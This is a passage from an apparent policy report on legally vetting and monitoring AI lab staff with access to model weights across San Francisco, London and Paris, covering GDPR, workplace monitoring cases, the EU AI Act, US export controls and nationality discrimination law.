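The lab needs a legitimate purpose, and preventing the theft of its weights is one. The check must also be necessary, which means that a less intrusive measure would not achieve the purpose about as well. Finally, the lab must show that the employee's privacy does not outweigh the lab's interest.

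Necessity is probably the hardest requirement for a vetting programme to meet. The Working Party wants employers to choose the least intrusive method, aim it at a specific risk and give prevention much more weight than detection. An employer that can block a website, for example, should do that instead of recording who visits it. By the same reasoning, a lab would struggle to justify asking about an ordinary researcher's debts if software caps what she can download, because her debts then matter little to the safety of the weights. It has a much stronger case for checking an administrator who can raise the cap. Access tiers therefore help the lab defend its vetting legally, since they limit the deepest checks to people whom technical controls can't stop.

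The opinion also discusses software that scans outgoing emails for confidential data. It says staff should know the scanner's rules and be warned before a suspicious message is sent, so that they can cancel it. This would help careless insiders, but it would also teach a thief what triggers a warning. For weights, the lab can avoid this problem by blocking large transfers outright.

The Working Party was stricter about equipment that decrypts all of an office's web traffic. It considered monitoring everything staff do online disproportionate, and said that if some logging is unavoidable, the equipment can be set to store nothing until it detects an incident. Software that learns each person's normal behaviour can't work that way, because it needs a record of ordinary days. The lab should confine such software to the weight store and the systems that guard it, and not use it to monitor web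 browsing.

Claire can still object to a check that passes all these tests. The lab must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

### Sensitive facts and criminal records

Article 9 gives extra protection to data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. To handle any of this data, the lab needs a specific exception as well as a lawful basis, and Article 9 lists no general exception for a company's own security.

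Much of the US clearance questionnaire would not be allowed under EU and UK data protection law. Questions about mental health are the obvious example, but even asking for a partner's name can be a legal problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can amount to handling sensitive data, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation.

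Claire's protest march probably reveals a political opinion. Article 9 has an exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but a photograph on a friend's page would not qualify.

European law still lets a lab check a candidate's identity before hiring. A member of staff can compare the candidate's face with a passport without an Article 9 exception, although software that does the same job usually needs one. Of the pre-hire checks, this one would have helped most in the known AI cases.

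Under Article 10, a private company may handle data on criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A strong legitimate interest is therefore not enough, and what companies may do differs from country to country.

### Notice, access and decisions by software

The lab must tell Claire and Tom what data it collects about them, why, from whom, and how long it will keep it. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, either can ask for a copy, which the lab must normally provide within a month. The secret counterintelligence file that Tom Lyons proposed to the US Senate would therefore be at least as hard to keep in Europe as in California.

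British law lets a company withhold information from the person it concerns to the extent that releasing it would obstruct the prevention or detection of crime. If a lab suspected an employee of copying weights, it could keep the investigation from them for as long as disclosure would have that effect. It could not apply this exception to every routine vetting file. Investigators should therefore write each report assuming its subject will read it, which would also discourage them from including gossip.

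Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as a rejection or dismissal. In the EU, a company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company does not avoid the rule by buying a score from a supplier. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an automated decision itself when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. A firm that sells insider-risk scores could be in the same position if its customers follow them without much thought.

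The UK relaxed its version of the rule on automated decisions in February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new rule as allowing these decisions with safeguards, unless they involve sensitive data. People can still object and ask for a human to intervene, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). The lab should still keep an investigator in charge of these decisions in all three cities.

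### Monitoring and the right to private life

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK and every EU member state, and its court decided the leading case on monitoring at work. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, brought the case. In 2007 his employer monitored a Yahoo Messenger account that it had asked him to open to communicate with customers, then confronted him with 45 pages of his messages, including intimate ones to his brother and fiancée. It dismissed him for using company equipment for personal purposes, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

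In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life, according to its press release, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The national judges had not established whether anyone had warned him that the company might read his messages, or why the company needed to read them. The court's question-and-answer paper, *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), lists the factors that national courts must now consider. The table applies these factors to two things the lab might do.

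| Factor | Logging who copies weights | Reading an engineer's private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Easy to give | Essential before anyone opens the content |
| Extent of the intrusion | One system and no conversations | Family, health and friends |
| Legitimate reasons | The owner can't take back a stolen copy | Weightier reasons, such as evidence against this engineer |
| Less intrusive methods | Hard to find | The access logs may answer the question |
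| Consequences and use of the results | Security only, never performance reviews | A dismissal over something unrelated would look bad |
| Safeguards | Few readers and a fixed deletion date | Senior approval and a narrow search |

The lab's most useful measure rates well in every row of the table. OpenAI reportedly searched personal phones in its leak investigation, and such searches would be much harder to defend in France or the UK than in the US.

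Secret monitoring is occasionally lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted about ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket where stock had been going missing and managers had good reason to suspect staff.

### H&M's notes on its employees

Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million in 2020 for violations affecting several hundred people at its service centre in Nuremberg. *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations* (2020), a notice republished by the European Data Protection Board, describes the violations.

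Team leaders held "Welcome Back Talks" with staff returning from holiday or sick leave, and in many cases recorded symptoms and diagnoses. Some also wrote down family problems and religious beliefs they had learned about in casual conversation. The company used the notes in decisions about people's jobs, and up to 50 other managers could read some of them. The practice went back to at least 2014 and came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made the files accessible to the whole company for several hours. The regulator received about 60 gigabytes of data.

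An insider-risk programme could easily produce the same kind of archive. If the lab asks managers to watch for debt, drinking and odd moods, some will keep notes on everyone. Managers should instead report specific conduct, such as a request for access that nobody can explain, to the security team when it happens, and keep no running file.

### Recent French decisions

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, punished 16 organisations in 2025 over video surveillance of staff, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026).

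The largest recent case concerned Amazon's French warehouses. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes how workers' handheld scanners reported several kinds of pause and any item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. CNIL considered this excessive and fined the company €32 million. In December 2025 France's highest administrative court accepted three of the disputed indicators and cut the fine to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. It accepted them partly because the idle-time indicator ignored pauses of ten minutes or less. An alarm that responds only to unusually large transfers of weights has a similar advantage.

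Amazon lost on storage because it could not explain why it needed every indicator for 31 days. For a lab, 31 days would be far too short, since a patient thief might spread the copying over months. A lab also has a better reason to keep some records longer, because it needs them for security, while Amazon used its data to plan work and coach staff. In its 2021 recommendation on security logs, CNIL accepts six months to a year in ordinary cases. Even a year would have been too short for Google, which searched Linwei Ding's history about 19 months after his first upload. With 12 months of logs, it would have missed the first seven months of his copying. The lab should write down why it needs longer, and apply the longer period only to the weight store.

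CNIL also fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024. Lewis Silkin's *Real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025) reports that the firm's software counted 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement as inactivity, and that two cameras continuously recorded sound and video. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the software also regularly took screenshots of home workers' computers. An AI lab might want screenshots to catch someone who copies text from a confidential document, as Ding did, but it would have to limit them to a few protected systems and show that it could not block the copying instead.

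The department store La Samaritaine had a better reason to monitor its staff secretly, because thefts from its storerooms had increased. In August 2023 it installed cameras disguised as smoke detectors, which employees found within weeks. According to the EDPB's *Hidden cameras*, CNIL fined the store €100,000 because it had done no prior legal analysis, had not documented that the cameras were temporary, and had not told its data protection officer, the in-house adviser on privacy, until weeks later. The cameras also recorded conversations.

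A lab in Paris could probably film a suspect as OpenAI did in its conference room, provided it documented its reasons and an end date and consulted its data protection officer beforehand, and did not record sound.

### National rules in France, Germany and the UK

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries add more specific rules on employee data, by law or through collective agreements. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that national rules that only repeat the GDPR do not count as more specific rules. In December 2024 it added that collective agreements cannot set a lower standard than the GDPR.

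**France.** The Labour Code requires an employer's questions to an applicant to have a direct and necessary link with the job. The employer must tell staff in advance about any method it uses to collect information on them. In companies with at least 50 employees, it must also consult the elected staff committee before it introduces monitoring. The committee cannot veto the plan, but a court can suspend it if the employer starts before the consultation ends. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of AI tools because the consultation was still under way.

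Employers may ask to see an extract from Claire's criminal record that only she can request. It mainly lists unsuspended prison sentences of more than two years, so her 18-month sentence would normally not appear. The lab may look at the extract if the job justifies it, but should not keep a copy.

In the United Kingdom, the lab can ask Tom for a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service, which shows only "unspent" convictions. A conviction becomes spent after a set period, and the person can then generally answer an employer's questions as if it had never happened. For prison sentences of more than one year and up to four years, the period ends four years after the sentence ends. Tom's conviction became spent after five and a half years, so his certificate will be blank.

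Fuller certificates exist for jobs on a statutory list, which includes teaching but not work at an AI lab. The lab would commit an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018 if it made Tom request his own police record and hand it over. San Francisco's seven-year limit also excludes Owen's conviction, so the lab can't use a nine-year-old theft in any of its three cities.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in 2023. The ICO expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and to choose the least intrusive method. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime, and with senior management's approval.

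**Germany.** If the lab opened an office in Munich and its staff elected a works council, the lab would need the council's consent to use any technical system that could monitor behaviour or performance. German courts apply this rule to almost any software that keeps a log. The lab would also need consent for staff questionnaires, so the council could block a private version of the clearance form. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

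German courts also expect an employer to have grounds for suspicion before using intrusive surveillance. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court refused to let a company rely on evidence from software that recorded a web developer's every keystroke, because the company had no concrete grounds for suspecting him when it installed the software. A German works council gives staff much more influence than a French committee does, and the British rules require no equivalent approval. Seeking the council's approval could slow a lab down, but staff may resent monitoring less if their representatives have approved it, and the lab needs staff to report suspicious approaches.

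### The UK's new basis for crime and security

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the UK a seventh lawful basis for processing personal data, "recognised legitimate interest", which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Mayer Brown, *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest*, 2026). It covers a short list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. A company relying on it does not have to weigh its interest against the employee's, because Parliament has in effect already done so (Wiggin, *Recognised Legitimate Interest*).

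One approved purpose, quoted in the ICO's *Crime condition*, is "detecting, investigating or preventing crime". Copying weights without permission would probably be an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, and obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power is a crime under the National Security Act 2023. If the logs show Tom copying files at night, the lab can investigate on this basis.

In an example from the ICO's *Crime compatibility condition*, an employer reuses a sign-in register kept for health and safety to check whether an employee accused of assault was on site. A London lab could presumably reuse its door records in the same way to check whether someone else had been using Tom's badge. The ICO adds that a company that meets the crime condition will probably also meet one of the conditions for handling data on criminal offences.

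The new basis should help mainly once a lab has a suspect, because routine screening is harder to justify. A lab could argue that yearly checks prevent crime or, separately, that they safeguard national security. Private companies can use the national security condition, which also covers public security. The ICO's *National security, public security and defence condition* gives the example of a company using it to watch for overcrowding at a venue. But the lab would still have to show that screening is necessary, and the whole-company check in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 62 people for every insider it found. Employees may also object, and the rules on sensitive data, notice and access still apply. Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) predicts little practical effect on employers' use of legitimate interests.

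### Sending files to San Francisco

The lab exports Claire's data if its security team opens her file from the head office in the United States. The GDPR allows this only with an approved safeguard. The simplest is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies certify that they follow certain rules. The lab's certification would have to cover staff data specifically, and a British extension is available for Tom's file. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025, but the Court of Justice had struck down the two earlier frameworks. Many companies therefore also sign standard contractual clauses, which require an assessment of American surveillance law.

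A better solution is to export less data by having reviewers in Paris and London keep the files. They could tell their colleagues in San Francisco only whether each person may have access. Defence contractors already handle clearances this way.

### An impact assessment for yearly checks

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. EU regulators advise one if a plan has at least two of nine warning signs. Vetting has at least three: it evaluates people, it may involve sensitive data, and employees are in a weak position to refuse. The assessment must describe the planned processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks.

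The lab wants yearly criminal record, credit and social media checks on all 200 people in the weights tier. The checks are meant to find people who might steal weights, or whom an outsider could bribe or pressure into doing so. Suppose 100 of the 200 work in San Francisco, 60 in London and 40 in Paris. The assessment covers the 100 in Europe.

A single criminal record check before an employee gets access to the weights is much easier to defend as necessary than a yearly check, which would rarely find anything new. The certificates leave out most old or minor offences, and a serious new offence would usually become obvious when the employee missed work.

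A yearly credit check would find even less. The credit reports that British employers can buy generally show only public information such as court judgments and insolvencies, so Tom's late payments would not appear unless the lender had sued him. In France, the central bank keeps a register of missed repayments, but employers cannot consult it. An employer in Europe would therefore lose most of the 15 weeks of warning that a credit alert gave in the earlier example, unless the engineer reported the debt himself.

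The social media check is the most intrusive, because it would collect information about opinions, beliefs and friendships. The Working Party opposes general screening of employees' profiles. But it accepts that an employer may monitor the LinkedIn profiles of former staff who are bound by non-compete clauses, if the employer has told them and has no less intrusive way to protect itself. The lab could similarly limit its check to looking for undeclared companies and second jobs on professional profiles and in public company registers. This might have revealed Ding's start-up, and would not cover Claire's protest march.

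If each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of innocent people and the errors are independent, about 14 of the 100 would get at least one false flag in the first year. Over five years, more than half would. At the base rate assumed for the whole lab, the expected number of insiders in the group is 0.1. A wrongly flagged employee could lose a promotion or her colleagues' trust. Hackers could also steal the vetting files.

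**What survives.** The assessment leaves a much smaller programme.

| Proposed yearly check | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | A basic certificate before access, and perhaps another every three years | A look at the extract before access, with no copy |
| Credit | A search for insolvencies and court judgments, only for staff who can copy weights or loosen the limits on them | None; the lab offers confidential help to staff who report debts |
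| Social media | Professional profiles and company registers, for undeclared outside work | The same |

The lab would also restrict the files to two or three reviewers, delete them on a fixed date, let people respond to any finding and ban managers from using the results for anything else. Its data protection officer has to advise on the assessment, and the lab should normally ask staff or their representatives for their views. If the risk is still high after these measures, the lab must consult the regulator before it starts vetting. In the EU, the regulator has eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six weeks.

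Regulators could disagree with some of these judgements, particularly the one on repeated certificates. The yearly sweep would be very hard to defend in either city. The lab loses little security without it, because two-person approval and transfer logs cover the same 100 people every day.

### What the EU's Code of Practice expects

The EU also wants AI companies to vet some of their staff. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commit to "background checks on employees and contractors" who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage such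 access. At the example lab, this covers the weights tier and anyone about to join it.

Signatories also promise to train staff to recognise and report insider threats, to limit how many people have loosely restricted access to weights, and to review who has access at least every six months. They also promise "periodic personnel integrity testing", which the code does not define. A lab might, for example, have someone ask a custodian to approve a copy of the weights without the required paperwork. To respect the Bărbulescu factors, the lab should tell staff that such tests happen, without giving the dates.

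*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (SCL, 2025).

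The code does not override the GDPR's limits, because it is voluntary and its introduction describes it as complementary to other EU laws. Article 10 of the GDPR requires a law that authorises the handling of criminal records, and the code is not a law. A lab can still cite the code as evidence that vetting people with access to weights serves a legitimate purpose.

The two sets of rules can be reconciled because Samwald and colleagues do not specify in the code what a background check must contain. It could include an identity check, references, past employment and a basic criminal record certificate. Companies may also substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. The programme that remains after the impact assessment should therefore satisfy the code, though it would be much less thorough than a US clearance investigation. Closer checks on a person's life would need a government's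 involvement.

### The AI Act's limits on watching workers

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, and it applies to job interviews. The Commission interprets the safety exception as covering the protection of life and health, but not the protection of property against theft. The lab therefore can't use software that looks for nervousness in Claire's face or voice during a vetting interview. The ban doesn't cover a program that judges the tone of her written messages, but the GDPR and the Bărbulescu factors would still make that hard to justify.

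The Act classes other tools as high-risk, including AI systems that evaluate job applicants or monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Software that profiles administrators and scores each one's risk of stealing something seems to fit that description. An employer that uses a high-risk system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives beforehand.

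These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for employment tools now start on 2 December 2027. The delay gives the lab's Paris office little extra freedom, because the GDPR already requires notice and an impact assessment for the same software, and the Labour Code requires the lab to consult the staff committee. The UK has no equivalent of the Act, so the ICO's guidance and the UK GDPR will remain the main limits on such tools in London.

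## Nationality, export controls and discrimination law

Normally, only US citizens can hold a US security clearance. If the example lab copied that rule, it would lose many of its best researchers and probably break employment law in San Francisco, London and Paris. But the US government can order a company to keep foreign staff away from a model, as it did in June 2026. A lab therefore has to know which employees such an order would cover, without treating them worse because of their nationality.

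### How much the companies depend on foreign researchers

Studies of AI talent usually classify researchers by the country of their first degree, which is easier to find out than their nationality. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Of those who worked at US institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. Of the 100 people in the sample who had studied in China and worked in the United States, 87 were still at US institutions six years later and ten had gone to Chinese ones.

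China's share of the world's top researchers has grown since then. According to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), people with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 29% of the NeurIPS sample in 2019 and 47% in 2022. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites *The Economist*'s figure of half in 2025. However, more of these researchers now stay in China.

The companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff. According to an article in Lawfare, up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. The share who count as foreign under export law must be smaller, because it excludes naturalized citizens and permanent residents.

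### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026).

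The dispute was about use of the models, not any employee's conduct. According to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them. Amazon had told officials that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

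Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, dated 26 June, in which Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off limits. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government. Global access to Fable 5 then resumed, according to Fortune (2026).

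The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

That objection is weaker for staff who handle model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user sees only the model's answers, but that giving an employee direct access to the weights probably releases technology. A future order limited to foreign staff who handle weights would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the June order.

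Such an order is quite possible. Just Security cites a report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models and dropped the idea after the industry objected. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released a letter of 18 June asking whether the department intended to send similar orders to other developers. A lab should be able to withdraw selected employees' access within hours, so that it doesn't have to stop everyone's work.

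### Deemed exports

US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague as an export, even if the conversation takes place in a San Francisco office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) call this a deemed export. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. A company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country.

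A similar rule applies to American technology abroad. If staff in the lab's London office show controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, that can count as a deemed re-export to China.

Military technology comes under a stricter set of rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts under the EAR, while every citizenship the person has ever held counts under ITAR.

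| Employee in San Francisco | Destination under the EAR | Destination under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None: no licence needed | None: no licence needed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China | China |
| Former Chinese citizen, now Canadian, on a work visa | Canada | China and Canada |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, on a work visa | United Kingdom | India and the United Kingdom |

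These categories are poor guides to loyalty. The Chinese citizen's status changes when she gets a green card, but her family, friends and opinions stay the same. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, had been a legal resident since 2020. If that means he had a green card, export rules would have treated him like an American.

No export control specific to model weights is being enforced. A regulation of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes it as rescinded that May, while Mayer Brown describes it as still formally in place but not enforced. Either way, a lab does not currently seem to need a licence just because a Chinese engineer works with its weights.

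An AI company may need an export license for what its model produces. In July 2026 the lawyers Khawam and Schnabel argued in Just Security that a model's answers can contain controlled technology. For example, an employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a chemical weapon might receive information that the company could not lawfully send to her home country.

### Licences and technology control plans

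Each licence application covers one person. The employer describes the technology and the job, and encloses the person's résumé with an explanation of any gap in work or education. The bureau's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts its conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will be diverted. The conditions usually include a yearly report on the employee's status. The employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the licence arrives.

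The employer must also submit a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what and how the company will enforce those limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* list six elements of a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

The example lab already has most of these in its access tiers, locked rooms and transfer logs. It would have to add a record of which employees need a licence for which technology. Khawam and Schnabel also recommend logging what staff ask internal models and what the models answer, because a log of opened files would not show that a model had just generated something controlled. Those logs would themselves be sensitive, because anyone who could read them would have the most dangerous answers the model had given.

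### The test of substantive contacts

ITAR also lets some companies judge employees by their ties and conduct. Section 126.18 (eCFR, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*) applies to foreign companies that lawfully receive unclassified American military technology and employ people from other countries, such as a British arms manufacturer with an Indian engineer. The company may share the technology with such an employee if the local government has cleared them. Otherwise, it must screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

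The contacts include regular travel to such a country, a home there, business relationships there, pay from it, continued allegiance to it, and recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

Under the regulation, nationality alone does not bar anyone. But substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, raise a presumption of risk that only the State Department can lift. A Chinese engineer who calls her parents every week is in continuing contact with Chinese nationals, so the test, applied mechanically, would flag almost every Chinese employee and many Americans with Chinese relatives.

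The test was written for foreign recipients of military technology, so it also does not bind or protect an AI company in San Francisco. The lab can use the test's list of contacts as a set of questions, but should drop the presumption. About the Sunday call, the lab mainly needs to know whether anyone has used her parents to ask about her work.

### Vetting foreign staff or excluding them

Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to combine control plans with vetting that gets deeper as access grows. Most foreign employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with official lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons or hacking would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who can move weights or disable safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, undergo continuous vetting and be judged against criteria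 similar to the 13 clearance guidelines. The government would help with the vetting and publish clear rules, so that companies don't have to infer them from letters to a competitor.

Khawam and Schnabel accept that this won't settle every case. The EAR let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. For military technology, a licence for a Chinese citizen would not be granted, according to Mississippi State University's *Are foreign nationals who are citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea*. They would therefore bar Chinese nationals from some weapons tests, but not from the models in general.

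Others would simply ban Chinese citizens, though so far they have proposed this mainly for government laboratories. In January 2026, eleven US senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, according to ANI (2026). LatestLY reports that about 3,200 Chinese nationals received approval to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. Paul Dabbar, a former senior Energy Department official, had earlier recommended a ban that allowed exceptions. He told a Senate committee that China had been carrying out successful thefts for a generation, Han reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

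A supporter could make a good case for extending the ban to AI companies. The Chinese government can threaten an employee's relatives even if she is loyal, and a private investigator in California can't find out much about her life in Wuhan. Khawam and Schnabel's review would depend heavily on what she chose to disclose. The US government excludes foreigners from ordinary clearances even though it has far better information than any company.

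The effect of a ban depends on how much more likely Chinese nationals are to steal weights than other staff, which nobody has measured. Suppose 20 of the 200 people in the example lab's weights tier are Chinese nationals, and each is five times as likely to steal weights as each of the other 180. Replacing all 20 with people of other nationalities would reduce expected thefts by about 29%. Cutting the tier from 200 people to 70, with the same mix of nationalities, would reduce them by 65%. A ban would match that reduction only if Chinese nationals were about 20 times as likely to steal weights as everyone else.

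Doing both would bring the reduction to about 75%. But even if the people the lab excluded for their nationality were five times as risky as their colleagues, about 99.6% of them would be honest, given the base rate assumed for the whole lab.

Those people would also take their skills elsewhere. Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers went to China, but one of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes some of the best models with downloadable weights. A ban would give more people a reason to follow him and take what they remember with them. It could also discourage those who stayed from reporting security concerns, because an engineer who expects suspicion is less likely to report that a stranger has contacted her parents. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled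 them.

The better of the two policies is to vet staff more deeply as their access increases, but Khawam and Schnabel's account of it has a gap. They discuss state rules on background reports at length but do not address the federal bans on choosing employees by citizenship or national origin.

### Citizenship and national origin in US law

The Immigration and Nationality Act (U.S. Code, 2020 edition) forbids employers with more than three staff from rejecting or dismissing "protected individuals" because of their citizenship status. Protected individuals include US citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The act allows such discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

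The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that export rules fall outside this exception because they contain no hiring requirements, though employers sometimes assume otherwise. The rules only limit what a company may show an employee, so a job advertisement that demands US citizenship "because of export controls" is usually illegal.

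General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 over a related mistake, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). It had combined its export check with its check that new employees were allowed to work in the United States, and required green card holders to show a foreign passport. Green card holders need no export licence, so the passport served no purpose. The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it misunderstood ITAR and restricted a project to US citizens. Honda's aircraft company paid about $44,600 in 2019 over job advertisements with a similar restriction.

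The Justice Department advises employers to keep the two checks and their paperwork separate, to do the export check only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to tell employees the reason for the questions.

People on temporary work visas are not protected individuals, so they cannot bring citizenship discrimination claims under this act. They can still bring claims under Title VII, which bars discrimination by national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that a citizenship rule violates Title VII if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A lab that rejected Chinese visa holders but hired Canadian ones would have trouble explaining the difference, and Title VII's national security exception would not cover the lab's own policy.

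The lab might try to avoid the problem by opening the weights tier only to people whom export law treats as American, including green card holders and refugees. That would probably satisfy the immigration act, but the lab could still be sued under section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866. The federal appeals court that covers California had already applied the statute to discrimination against foreigners, and in 2024 it allowed a US citizen to sue Meta under the same statute for allegedly preferring visa holders.

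### British and European rules

Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, together with colour and ethnic or national origins. A London employer who turns someone down because she is Chinese has discriminated against her directly, and an ordinary business reason is no defence. The act has one exception for jobs that require a particular nationality and another for measures that safeguard national security. Under both exceptions, the employer must show that its action was proportionate. It is uncertain how a tribunal would apply either one to a private AI company, but a blanket ban on a nationality would be hard to defend if the company had never tried two-person approval.

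Rules that look neutral can also be unlawful. If the lab refused anyone who had visited China in the past year, it would exclude far more Chinese applicants than British ones. It could justify the rule as a proportionate way to protect the weights, but asking about the purpose of the trip would serve the same aim with less harm.

EU law protects EU citizens more than other people against discrimination by nationality. Citizens of member states have a right to work throughout the Union, and private employers may not discriminate between them by nationality. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 protects everyone against discrimination by racial or ethnic origin, but it expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a lender had not discriminated by ethnic origin when it demanded extra proof of identity from a customer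 born outside the EU, because country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin.

A Chinese applicant in Paris thus has less protection under EU law than an Italian one, but French law provides much of what is missing. The Labour Code forbids employers to reject someone for belonging to a particular nation, unless a genuine and proportionate job requirement justifies it. Refusing to hire on that ground is also a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to €45,000.

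### One applicant in three cities

Yan, a hypothetical engineer, is a Chinese citizen who earned her doctorate in California and works there on a temporary visa. She applies to maintain the servers that protect the example lab's weights. She visits her parents in Wuhan every year, and last year a Chinese start-up paid her $4,000 for a lecture, which she mentions in her application.

A San Francisco lab should first choose the best candidate, with no nationality condition in the advertisement, and then check whether the job involves controlled technology. If the servers hold controlled chip designs, for example, the lab can apply for a licence or move the designs somewhere the candidate can't access them. If it withdraws the offer merely to avoid the paperwork, it risks a claim that the real reason was her national origin.

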